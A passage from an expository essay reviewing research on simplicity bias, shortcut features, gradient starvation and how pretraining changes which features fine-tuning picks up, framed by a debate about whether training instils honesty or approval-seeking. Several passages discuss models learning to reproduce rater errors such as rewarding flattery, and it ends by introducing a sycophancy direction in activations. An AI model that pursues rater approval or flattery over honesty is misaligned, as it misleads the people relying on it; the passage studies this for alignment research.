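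Mingard and colleagues added to this evidence by predicting how complex the functions found by trained networks would be. They based the predictions on how often random parameters produce each function and how well the function fits the data. The predictions captured the main trends for both the strongly and the weakly biased networks, and gradient descent did not make up for the weaker bias. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the bias, because changing the range of starting parameters also changes where gradient descent begins.

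Networks' ability to generalize can't depend entirely on the details of SGD. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that networks trained without gradients also generalize well, and that experiments comparing SGD with gradient descent on the full dataset found differences of at most a few per cent.

Not every architecture favours simplicity. In *Neural Redshift*, Damien Teney and colleagues (2024) also studied networks with random parameters and argued that the preference depends on components such as the activation function, the operation each unit applies to its input. They found that other choices could shift the preference toward more complex functions. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, widening the range of starting parameters weakened the bias in networks with the tanh activation function but barely changed it in those with ReLU, a common alternative.

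The optimizer may matter more in large systems. Mingard and colleagues claim to address only why networks generalize at all, not why some generalize better than others. They think SGD probably helps networks learn useful features, and that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 likely comes from biases that the optimizer adds. Their evidence that volume matters is therefore strongest for small networks, which are least like the systems in the debate about goals.

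The derivation of spectral bias suggests that architecture and optimizer often both contribute to the bias. The factor (1 − *ηλ*) comes from gradient descent, but *λ* depends on the network's architecture, its starting parameters and the data. If an architecture responds to similar inputs in similar ways, gradient descent will learn smooth functions first. The same architecture may also produce smooth functions from random parameters. Evidence that architecture and optimizer favour the same function therefore doesn't show which is responsible.

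### Simple structures from random genomes

Dingle and colleagues tested their bound on RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, and it folds when some of these units bond to each other. In this test, the sequence of units is the input and the pattern of bonds is the output. A chain of 55 units has about 10³³ possible sequences but only about 10¹³ possible patterns, which means many sequences produce the same pattern.

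They used a standard program to fold 20,000 random sequences, then estimated how likely each pattern was. The probabilities followed the bound well, and complex patterns were much rarer than simple ones. For chains of this length, fewer than 0.1% of the patterns account for more than half of all sequences. The value of *a* was about 0.32, so ten extra bits of complexity lowered the bound about ninefold.

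The same reasoning might explain why many protein complexes, clusters of proteins bound together, are symmetrical. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) explains that a symmetrical pattern of bonds takes less information to describe. A ring of six identical proteins, for example, can use the same kind of bond six times, while an irregular cluster may need several kinds. Random mutations are therefore more likely to produce the ring.

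In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) presented the bias toward simplicity as a general feature of evolution. Later that year, in a *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, they summarized their claim as a strong bias "in the arrival of variation" toward forms with simple descriptions. A bias at this stage matters because natural selection can only act on variants that mutation has already produced.

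Suppose one in 10,000 births produces a simple variant that helps an animal a little, and one in a billion produces a complex variant that helps it more. In a population with 10,000 births per generation, the simple variant appears about once a generation and the complex one about once every 100,000 generations. The simple variant has many chances to catch on before the complex one exists, so it can spread to the whole population even though the complex one is fitter.

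The bound requires many more inputs than outputs, not a shortage of space, so this explanation differs from the idea that evolution prefers short instructions because the genome has little room. Valle Pérez and colleagues similarly expect the probabilities in networks to change little as the number of parameters grows, once a network can express every function. That weakens the inference that a network with hundreds of billions of parameters must have a much weaker simplicity bias than a small genome. A small genome may still add its own pressure toward simplicity, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue.

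### From molecules to motives

The mathematics shared by genomes and network parameters supports only the claim that when a simple map has many more inputs than outputs, random inputs tend to produce outputs with short descriptions. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) cautions that researchers have yet to work out which systems show this bias.

Nobody appears to have measured simplicity bias for motives. Researchers would need to determine which motives a large sample of random genomes produces and how complex each motive is. They can make the equivalent measurement for RNA shapes because a program predicts how a sequence folds, but no program predicts an animal's desires from its DNA. Even for body shapes, clear evidence is harder to get than for molecules. *Bias in the arrival of variation* found simplicity bias in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins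 designed as a simplified model of development, but real development is much harder to analyze.

The taste for sweetness may therefore be simple because simple drives arose more often, but this extrapolates from molecules to minds. Selection could also have favoured the drive because it was immediately useful or because it needed little brain tissue. These explanations can all be partly true, but not all of them have a counterpart in gradient descent.

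There is a similar gap for networks. Researchers have sampled random networks that compute small functions, but a network with random parameters has no goals to count. Fine-tuning adds another problem. If the input is a small change to a pretrained model's parameters, the map is no longer simple, because it includes everything the model learned in pretraining and takes billions of bits to describe.

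The exact inequality still applies to such a map because it uses *K*(*x* | map), the description length given the map. Random changes to a pretrained model could therefore favour behaviour that is easy to describe in terms of what the model has already learned. The argument that a goal can refer to an existing concept relies on the same kind of conditional description length. But we can't tell from the inequality whether honesty or approval has the shorter description, and gradient descent doesn't make random changes.

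### Random mutations and directed updates

Gradient descent can search much more efficiently than evolution because mutations are random, while a gradient gives a direction for every parameter at once. The advantage grows with the number of parameters. In a network with a trillion parameters, a small step in a random direction would typically change the loss by less than a millionth as much as a gradient step of the same length, and would be as likely to raise it as to lower it. Even the best of a million random steps would lower the loss by only about five millionths as much as the gradient step. Practical gradient-free methods can do better by combining information from many trials, but they still don't calculate the best direction directly.

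Gradient descent can therefore reach functions that random sampling would almost never produce, as long as small changes toward them keep reducing the loss. The rule FIRST, which transformers learn well despite its tiny volume for long strings, may be an example. A complex goal that is rare among random parameters might likewise be easy to reach if each step toward it improved the model's score.

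But gradient descent still depends on such a path, and as Hubinger and colleagues pointed out, it doesn't favour parts that are useful only when combined with others the network lacks. Evolution has a similar difficulty, though mutations that make no immediate difference can spread by chance and later become useful together.

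## Which feature a network learns when an easy one and the intended one both fit

Cotra's explanation of the colour and shape classifier was that an easy feature can remove the pressure to learn another. Researchers have studied which features networks learn by training them on datasets in which two or more features predict the label, then checking which ones they use. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Most of the networks started from random parameters, so the results mainly show what gradient descent does without concepts learned in pretraining.

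### One simple feature beside 249 complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the boundary a classifier needs to use it. Each feature in their artificial datasets was a single number. For the simplest feature, one class had negative values and the other had positive values, so one threshold separated them. For the complex features, the two classes alternated in five or seven bands along the number line, so a classifier needed several thresholds.

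A typical dataset had one simple feature and 49 five-band features, and each feature predicted the label perfectly by itself. After training a network, Shah and colleagues replaced the value of one feature, or the values of a group of features, in each test example with those from another example chosen at random. The network's performance falls to chance if it depends entirely on the replaced features, and its outputs stay the same if it ignores them.

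The researchers scored how well the outputs separated the two classes, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect separation. Randomizing all the complex features at once left the score at 1.0, while randomizing the simple feature alone reduced it to 0.5, so the networks were relying only on the simple one. This happened in three kinds of network, and one kind gave the same result with 249 complex features beside the simple one. When the simple feature was absent, networks trained on the same number of examples did learn the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

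A second dataset placed handwritten digits above photographs, with a zero above a car in one class and a one above a truck in the other. Four standard image networks classified these images perfectly by the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was a worse predictor. In another artificial dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each seven-band feature allowed 100%. The networks got about 95% of test examples right, and their accuracy fell to chance when Shah and colleagues randomized the simple feature. But their accuracy on the training data was at least 98%, which suggests that they memorized many of the exceptions to the simple feature's pattern without learning the complex features. A combination of several independently trained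 networks still ignored every complex feature.

These features were all built by hand. Morwani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic images, including Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They searched for a small set of directions in the input that determined the network's answer. When they combined those directions from one image with the remaining directions from another, the output hardly changed from what it was for the first image. A second network trained only on the remaining directions could still classify the images well, so the first network had ignored useful information.

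### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to strong and weak features and traced it to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For an example with label *y*, which is 1 or −1, and network output *f*, the loss is

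loss = log(1 + e^(−*yf*))

The product *yf* is positive when the network is right, and it grows as the network becomes more confident. The size of the gradient with respect to the output is

pull = 1 / (1 + e^(*yf*))

At the start of training, *f* is near 0 and the pull is 0.5. Once *yf* reaches 5, the pull is about 0.0067, roughly 75 times smaller. Each parameter's update is this pull multiplied by the parameter's effect on the output, so an easy feature that makes the network confident also shrinks the updates it would need to learn other features.

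Suppose a linear classifier takes a weighted sum of two features that always have the same sign as the label. The easy one has size 3 and the hard one has size 1. If both weights start at zero, the easy feature's weight grows three times as fast, and each unit of weight changes the output three times as much, so the easy feature contributes nine times as much to the output. When *yf*, the label times the output, reaches 5, the easy feature supplies 4.5 and the hard one 0.5, and learning nearly stops. Without the easy feature, the hard one would have supplied all 5, but it would have taken ten times as long. If the two features disagree on a new example, the classifier follows the easy one.

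A linearized network trained with squared error learns each pattern independently, as in the linear account of spectral bias, but with cross-entropy the features affect one another. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that, in a linearized network trained with cross-entropy and a small penalty on parameter size, strengthening the stronger of two coupled features lowers the network's final response to the weaker one.

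They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points. When a straight line could not separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that fitted their shape. After they shifted the groups slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary that passed very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not bring back the curve.

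Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every answer right by learning chess or by following the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, it makes no errors that would teach it chess, even though the book contains enough information to learn the game. They consider it harmless for the network to learn the arrows as long as it also learns to play.

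Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large outputs, so the network stays less confident and the gradient stays large enough for it to learn more features. They tested it on coloured digits whose labels depended on whether the digit was below 5. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test, compared with 68.4% for spectral decoupling and 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits.

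Colour was the better predictor in training, so a network could have relied on it without any simplicity bias. The improvement shows that the network could also learn about shape from the same data. But Pezeshki and colleagues warn that they used the test conditions to tune every method, and developers can't do that when they don't know how conditions will change.

### Availability against predictivity

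Shah and colleagues gave their simple features a different kind of boundary from their complex ones. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) instead varied each feature's availability, or how strongly it appears in the input, separately from its predictivity, or how often it indicates the right label.

Each example in their main experiment had two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The sign of the core feature gave the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut was usually less reliable. They spread both numbers across 100 inputs and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution. The shortcut carries information, so even the statistically best classifier gives it some weight. They therefore measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did, on a scale from 0 (no excess reliance)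 to 1 (the maximum). One network they illustrate scored 0.53.

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature and 85% predictive, networks relied on it more than its predictivity justified, and this excess grew with network depth.

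Linear networks showed relatively little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. A feature's size mattered a great deal in the linear example of gradient starvation because both features predicted the label perfectly, so learning almost stopped once the classifier was confident. When features are imperfect, the remaining errors keep adjusting the weights, which lets a linear classifier approach the best combination of features.

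Hermann and colleagues derived a similar result for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, using several approximations. In their formula, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

*a* · *μ*

Here *a* is the feature's amplification and *μ* is a number that rises with its predictivity. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, *μ* is about 1.28 and 1.04, so the bias favors the less reliable feature once it is amplified about 1.24 times as much as the other. This shows the direction of the bias but little about its size. The difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so a slightly stronger shortcut might have almost no practical effect.

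In images, a feature can be more available simply because it covers more area. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the circle's colour was the shortcut and the circle had four times the square's area, the network favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Backgrounds may be common shortcuts for the same reason. On the Waterbirds dataset, networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and they classified birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately when the researchers reduced the visible background or removed its colour.

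*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes measuring a feature's availability in realistic data by how closely the feature's labels line up with the patterns that a linearized network learns fastest. Researchers could use this measure on features that nobody deliberately made easy to learn.

Availability is the closest counterpart in these experiments to the easily sensed signal that triggers a cue-based drive. But evolution also shaped the senses, including the taste receptor that makes sugar easy to detect, whereas Hermann and colleagues set the strength of each input before training began.

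### The cost of a feature in bits

A network that keeps relying on an unreliable feature keeps making errors, and those errors add up as the dataset grows. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use this to predict when a network will switch to a better feature. They treat learning as an attempt to describe all the training labels in as few bits as possible:

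total cost = *L*(*p*) + sum over examples of −log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor *p*, and the second is the number needed to correct its predictions. Their sum has the same form as the earlier calculation that added the length of a goal to its misfit with human ratings.

Suppose a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while the intended rule takes 2,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut takes an average of

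−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits per example

With 1,000 examples, the shortcut costs about 520 bits in total and is much cheaper than the intended rule. With 10,000 examples, it costs about 4,740 bits and the intended rule is cheaper. The two are equal when the corrections have used up the difference of 1,950 bits, which happens after about 4,160 examples. A more reliable shortcut postpones the switch:

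| Shortcut's accuracy in training | Examples before the intended rule is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 4,160 |
| 99% | about 24,100 |
| 99.9% | about 171,000 |
| 100% | never |

The last row is the case of the chess book. The number of examples matters less than how many of them expose the shortcut.

To test the account, Marty and colleagues had to measure how many bits a network needs for each feature. They trained networks on data in which only one feature predicted the label, gradually increased the number of examples, and added up the excess error on new examples until learning levelled off. A feature counts as simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples, which is closer to availability than to the length of a computer program. The account still avoids what Carlsmith called trivial simplicity, because they measured each feature separately before predicting which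 one a network would use.

The test used handwritten digits, labelled by whether each was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right label and its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed numbers of examples at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976.

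The agreement is strong, but the networks had only two hidden layers and the task was simple, partly because measuring description length this way requires training a new network for each amount of data. The account also assumes that a network uses either one feature or the other, so it predicts sudden switches, whereas real networks changed gradually and could use both features for a while. In most realistic tasks, many features are partly reliable and hard to separate, and Marty and colleagues leave those cases to future work.

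The account may also help explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a simple feature that was right only 95% of the time. That feature determined the label for 90% of examples and gave no information about the other 10%. Specifying those remaining labels took one bit each, or 0.1 bits per example on average across the dataset. If a complex feature took *L* bits to describe, a network would need about 10*L* examples before switching to it. Without the simple feature, each example could provide up to about one bit, so *L* examples might be enough. A dataset could therefore be large enough for a network to learn the complex feature when the simple one is absent, but too small for the network to switch when both are present.

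### When more data favours the wrong feature

More data doesn't always move a network toward the intended feature. In a second experiment, Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit's shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Colour alone didn't help predict the label because it had opposite meanings in two equally common groups of images. But a pattern in the last column of pixels showed which group an image belonged to, and colour and group together gave the label exactly. To combine them, a network had to memorize 50 patterns for each group.

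Networks relied most on shape when they had an intermediate amount of data. With more data, they switched to the patterns. If those patterns changed after training, the networks with more data would do worse. The preference for simplicity had kept the networks relying on shape, the intended feature, until extra data overcame that preference.

As a rough example, suppose the intended rule takes 2,000 bits and matches 85% of the labels, while a rule that also predicts the mislabelled examples takes 10,000 bits and matches them all. Correcting the intended rule's errors takes about 0.61 bits per example, so by the same arithmetic the longer rule gives a shorter total description after about 13,100 examples. This applies only if the errors follow a pattern that the network can learn. Random errors add the same number of bits to every rule's total, but when errors are consistent, as when raters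 reward flattery, a more complex rule that reproduces them eventually gives the shorter total.

### Simple features that leave the answer open

In Shah and colleagues' dataset of digits and photographs, the digit alone determined the correct answer. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, changed the pairings so that the digit only narrowed the answer to two options. The network had to name what was in the photograph. A one appeared with either a car or a cat, and the other digit appeared with either a truck or a dog.

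The network learned to use both the digit and the photograph. The digit reduced four possible answers to two, and the photograph decided between them. When Du broke the pairings in the test, the network still answered "car" or "cat" for 99.73% of images with a one, and it classified 99% of the dogs beside a one as cats. Gradient starvation predicts this result, because the digit alone left errors that only the photograph could remove.

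But the network learned only enough from the photograph to remove those errors. It could tell vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time, while its accuracy on the four categories was 49.24%. During training it could use the digit to tell a cat from a dog, so it didn't need to learn that distinction from the photograph. A network can therefore learn only part of the intended feature alongside a shortcut, yet appear during training to have learned all of it.

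### Features that networks learn but don't use

A network may also have learned more than its answers show. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. On ordinary test images, its accuracy in the worst group was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, that accuracy rose to 94%, almost matching a network trained only on birds against grey. The network could recognize the birds, but its final layer gave the background too much weight.

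That network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so it may have been able to recognize birds before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from random parameters on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks misclassified every image in the worst-performing group with mismatched halves. To see what information the networks still held, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the values that fed the final layer.

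When the digit always matched the label, this classifier could recover the bottom half with high accuracy if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but did much worse if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label only 99% or 95% of the time, the classifier could recover the harder feature almost perfectly in all three datasets. A few exceptions were enough for the networks to learn the intended feature well, as we would expect from the compression account when the dataset is large.

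This suggested that a network could be fixed with little computation by retraining only its last layer on a small dataset where the shortcut fails. Kirichenko and colleagues found that on several standard tests this matched or beat methods that need much more computation. But retraining the last layer can't recover a distinction that the earlier layers have lost, and in Du's experiment it raised accuracy on the four categories only from 49.24% to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on photographs alone.

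*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that the method also needs data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Developers can deliberately collect such data only if they know or can guess what the shortcut is. For example, they can easily find chess games without arrows once someone has noticed the arrows.

Soares distinguishes between knowing what people want and caring about it. Similarly, a network can represent the intended feature accurately and still base its answers on another. Changing the weights in the last layer was often enough to correct this. Whether a goal would be as easy to redirect depends on whether it is as separate from the network's knowledge as a classifier's last layer is from its features.

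### Whether image networks favour texture

For years, texture was the best-known example of a shortcut in ordinary photographs. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually named the shape, while convolutional networks, the standard image networks of the time, usually named the texture. Many researchers concluded that these networks were biased toward texture.

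Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the images made texture artificially easy to use. The texture carried colour and small pieces of shape, and it covered the background as well as the object. They also cite an experiment in which networks classified by shape more often as the researchers faded the background texture. The objection about the background fits Hermann and colleagues' results on area. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

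Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A conventional network kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the overall shape. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, the network kept only 28%, while people kept 76%.

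Burgert and colleagues found that their smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. Part of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore reflect how much information each treatment removed. The two experiments also measure different things, since a network may follow texture when it conflicts with shape but depend mostly on shape in ordinary images, where the two agree.

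Both experiments are consistent with a preference for local information over the shape of the whole object, but the strength of that preference depended on training. The same network design kept 62% of its accuracy under the 6-by-6 shuffle when developers used a modern recipe that included more varied versions of each image and longer training. Networks trained on medical images relied most on colour, and those trained on aerial or satellite images relied more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs did.

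## Whether pretraining changes which features are easy

Unlike most of the networks in those experiments, a pretrained language model begins fine-tuning with features of grammar and meaning it has already learned from text. If the pointer argument is right, fine-tuning should be able to use these abstract features easily. Researchers have tested this by fine-tuning models on data in which a surface feature and a more abstract one both predict the answer. They have also measured how small a change to a model can produce a new behaviour.

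### Word overlap in place of meaning

The best-known early result was discouraging. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by the shortcut of answering yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. The shortcut fails for "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

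The shortcut works well on MNLI, the training dataset. Among its examples with full word overlap, 2,158 support the shortcut and 261 contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model can handle them with an extra rule about words like "not" and still ignore who did what.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on 30,000 new sentence pairs, half of which broke the shortcut. One of the models, BERT, had been pretrained on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. It scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On pairs that broke each of three versions of the shortcut, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

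Pretraining probably gave BERT the grammatical feature it needed, but fine-tuning on MNLI didn't make BERT rely on it. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier tests in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT's failures also became less severe when they added training pairs for which the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

### When models begin to prefer grammar

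BERT might have failed only because it was pretrained on too little text. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

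They then fine-tuned each model on 20 classification tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every training sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second class had neither property. Each test sentence had only one of the two properties, so the model's answers showed which feature it had learned. The test sentences also followed different templates from the training sentences, which made it hard to succeed by memorizing.

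A model can't prefer a feature it doesn't represent. Warstadt and colleagues therefore first trained each model on tasks in which only one feature predicted the label, and excluded the cases in which the model failed. Most models passed, including many pretrained on very little text. The failures were mainly on two grammatical features, in models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words.

Models needed far more pretraining text before they relied on grammatical features over surface ones. When both features fitted the training data perfectly, every model pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer mostly relied on the surface feature. Only the public RoBERTa often relied on the grammatical one, and even it used the surface feature much of the time. In tasks where the word "the" predicted the label perfectly, however, it usually relied on grammar instead.

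Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a few training examples with ones in which only the grammatical feature gave the right label. The more text a model had read, the fewer of these examples it needed before grammar began to win:

| Words read in pretraining | Corrective examples needed, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 |
| 10 million | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 30 to 100 |
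| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| about 30 billion | about 0, depending on the task |

This is good evidence that pretraining can change which features are easy to use. It also separates learning a feature from preferring it. But the last row comes from a single model that other researchers trained partly on other kinds of text, so the amount of text may not explain the whole improvement.

The models strongly preferred to rely on capitalization but had little preference for sentence length. The point at which a model starts to prefer abstract features therefore depends on the competing surface feature, even among simple properties of sentences.

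### Measuring how easily a model can extract a feature

These differences might be predictable from the pretrained model itself. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured extractability, or how easily a classifier can learn to detect a feature starting from what a pretrained model already represents. As in Marty and colleagues' experiments, a feature that is easy to learn takes few bits. Lovering and colleagues then compared the intended feature with the shortcut:

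relative extractability = bits for the shortcut / bits for the intended feature

A higher ratio means that the intended feature is easier to extract relative to the shortcut.

They first tried this on a small network without pretraining. It read lists of ten numbers, and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, the network learned to ignore the shortcut when only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted it. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network needed over a thousand times as many bits to learn it, and kept relying on the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it. "The first number equals the last" is a short rule in English, so this is another case where description length is a poor guide to what is easy for a network to learn.

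Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned several language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. They built 20 datasets in which a shortcut, such as the sentence's length or its opening word, coincided with correct grammar. They varied the share of examples that contradicted the shortcut from 0% to 50% and recorded the smallest share that gave nearly perfect results. The higher the ratio, the smaller the share the models needed. The rank correlation between the ratio and this share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

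When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models used it even if the two always appeared together in training. The optimistic view depends on this result. If pretraining makes the intended feature the easiest to extract, fine-tuning may select it without any examples that rule out the alternatives. Lovering and colleagues caution that they didn't show extractability causes a model to use a feature. Something else, such as how often the feature appears in text, could affect both.

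Their result also shows why making the intended feature easier to extract isn't enough. Suppose that with little pretraining, a model needs 2,000 bits to extract honesty and 1,500 to extract what a rater will approve of. With more pretraining, these fall to 100 and 50. The ratio of approval to honesty has then fallen from 0.75 to 0.5, so the model would need more evidence against approval than before, even though both features are easier to extract. Grammar may be an unusually favourable case, because reading more text does little to make the word "the" easier to detect.

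*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) is a theoretical study of how pretraining might weaken a shortcut in models that, like BERT, learn to predict hidden words from the words around them. Suppose one word in a sentence happens to correlate with the label, which makes it a possible shortcut. The model's prediction of that word from the rest of the sentence gives fine-tuning a feature that doesn't depend on the word itself. But the theory doesn't guarantee that this feature is the most informative one, because the model's prediction of a different word may rely on the shortcut word and predict the label better.

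Extractability matters in reinforcement learning too. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. They rewarded positive text when the prompt had the intended feature and negative text otherwise. In one task, the intended feature was a score above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review".

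The model learned the most extractable intended feature without any examples that contradicted the shortcut. For three harder features, such examples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data before the model stopped being misled by the shortcut. In the hardest task, the model began to get low reward when both features were present, possibly because it had learned to write negative text for every prompt. Cruz and colleagues note that they used a small model and studied one pair of features at a time. They also discarded runs in which training failed to produce a good policy.

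### How few parameters a new behaviour takes

Another way to measure how cheap a behaviour is for a pretrained model is to limit how many numbers fine-tuning can change. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wrote the fine-tuned parameters as

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *P*(*z*)

Here *θ*₀ is the full list of pretrained parameters, and *z* is a short list of *d* numbers. *P* is a fixed random rule that spreads those few numbers across all the parameters. Training can change only *z*. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest *d* that gives a good solution. They counted a solution as good if it reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning.

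To recognize paraphrases, the larger version of RoBERTa needed only 207 numbers, and the smaller version of BERT needed 1,608. At four bytes each, 207 numbers take up less than a kilobyte. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret this as the description length of the task given the pretrained model, which the pointer argument depends on. Their estimate is an upper limit, because searching in random directions is an inefficient way to find a small change.

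They also pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. The dimension fell over time, although the model never saw those tasks during pretraining. It also tended to be lower in larger models. This supports the claim that pretraining reduces the number of parameters needed to specify many later tasks.

The 90% standard is more lenient than it sounds. Suppose that ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85% on a task with two equally common answers, where guessing gets 50%. The standard is then 76.5%, only about three-quarters of the way from guessing to 85%. The remaining improvement may take many more parameters, and it could include the cases that separate the intended feature from a shortcut.

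Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method changes each of a model's weight matrices, *W*, to

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ

*U*, Σ and *V* describe the strongest directions in which *W* already acts, and each *P* is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*, which many weight matrices share. Reinforcement learning on 7,500 school mathematics problems brought a Qwen2.5 model with about 7.6 billion parameters to 91% accuracy by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes.

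The size of the improvement is less certain, because Morris and colleagues give the model's accuracy before training as 76% in their text but 88.2% in a table. The gain was therefore either about 15 points or about 4. Their results across six mathematics tests are more informative. Average accuracy was 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 numbers and 55.2% after full fine-tuning. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two-thirds of the full improvement, although the figures for the untrained and fully trained models came from an earlier study.

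Supervised training on worked solutions did much worse, reaching 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because supervised training pushes a model to reproduce every word of a solution, including details of style that don't affect the answer. In their reinforcement learning, each attempt was marked only right or wrong, so the reward carried at most one bit, which is less information than a worked solution contains but is all about success.

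Morris and colleagues also suggest that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. Differences between model families fit this explanation. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They tested only mathematics.

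*How Low Can You Go* (2026) found the same dependence on the model. The method kept much of the gain on Qwen2.5-7B but barely changed the accuracy of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Math models. Less restricted fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the Llama and Mistral models by about 19 points on the school problems. These models could therefore learn to do better, but not by moving along the few random directions the method allowed.

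How a task is presented can also affect how many parameters are needed to learn it. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) fine-tuned two Gemma models on worked solutions written with different reasoning strategies, and it links the more effective strategies to a lower intrinsic dimension. The number of parameters needed therefore depends on the particular model, task and set of examples, not on the concept alone.

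### A single direction for flattery

For some traits, researchers can change a model's behaviour without training any of its parameters. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find a direction for sycophancy, researchers collect activations while the model is giving flattering answers and while it is giving ordinary ones, then subtract one average from the other:

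*v* = average activations with flattery − average activations without it

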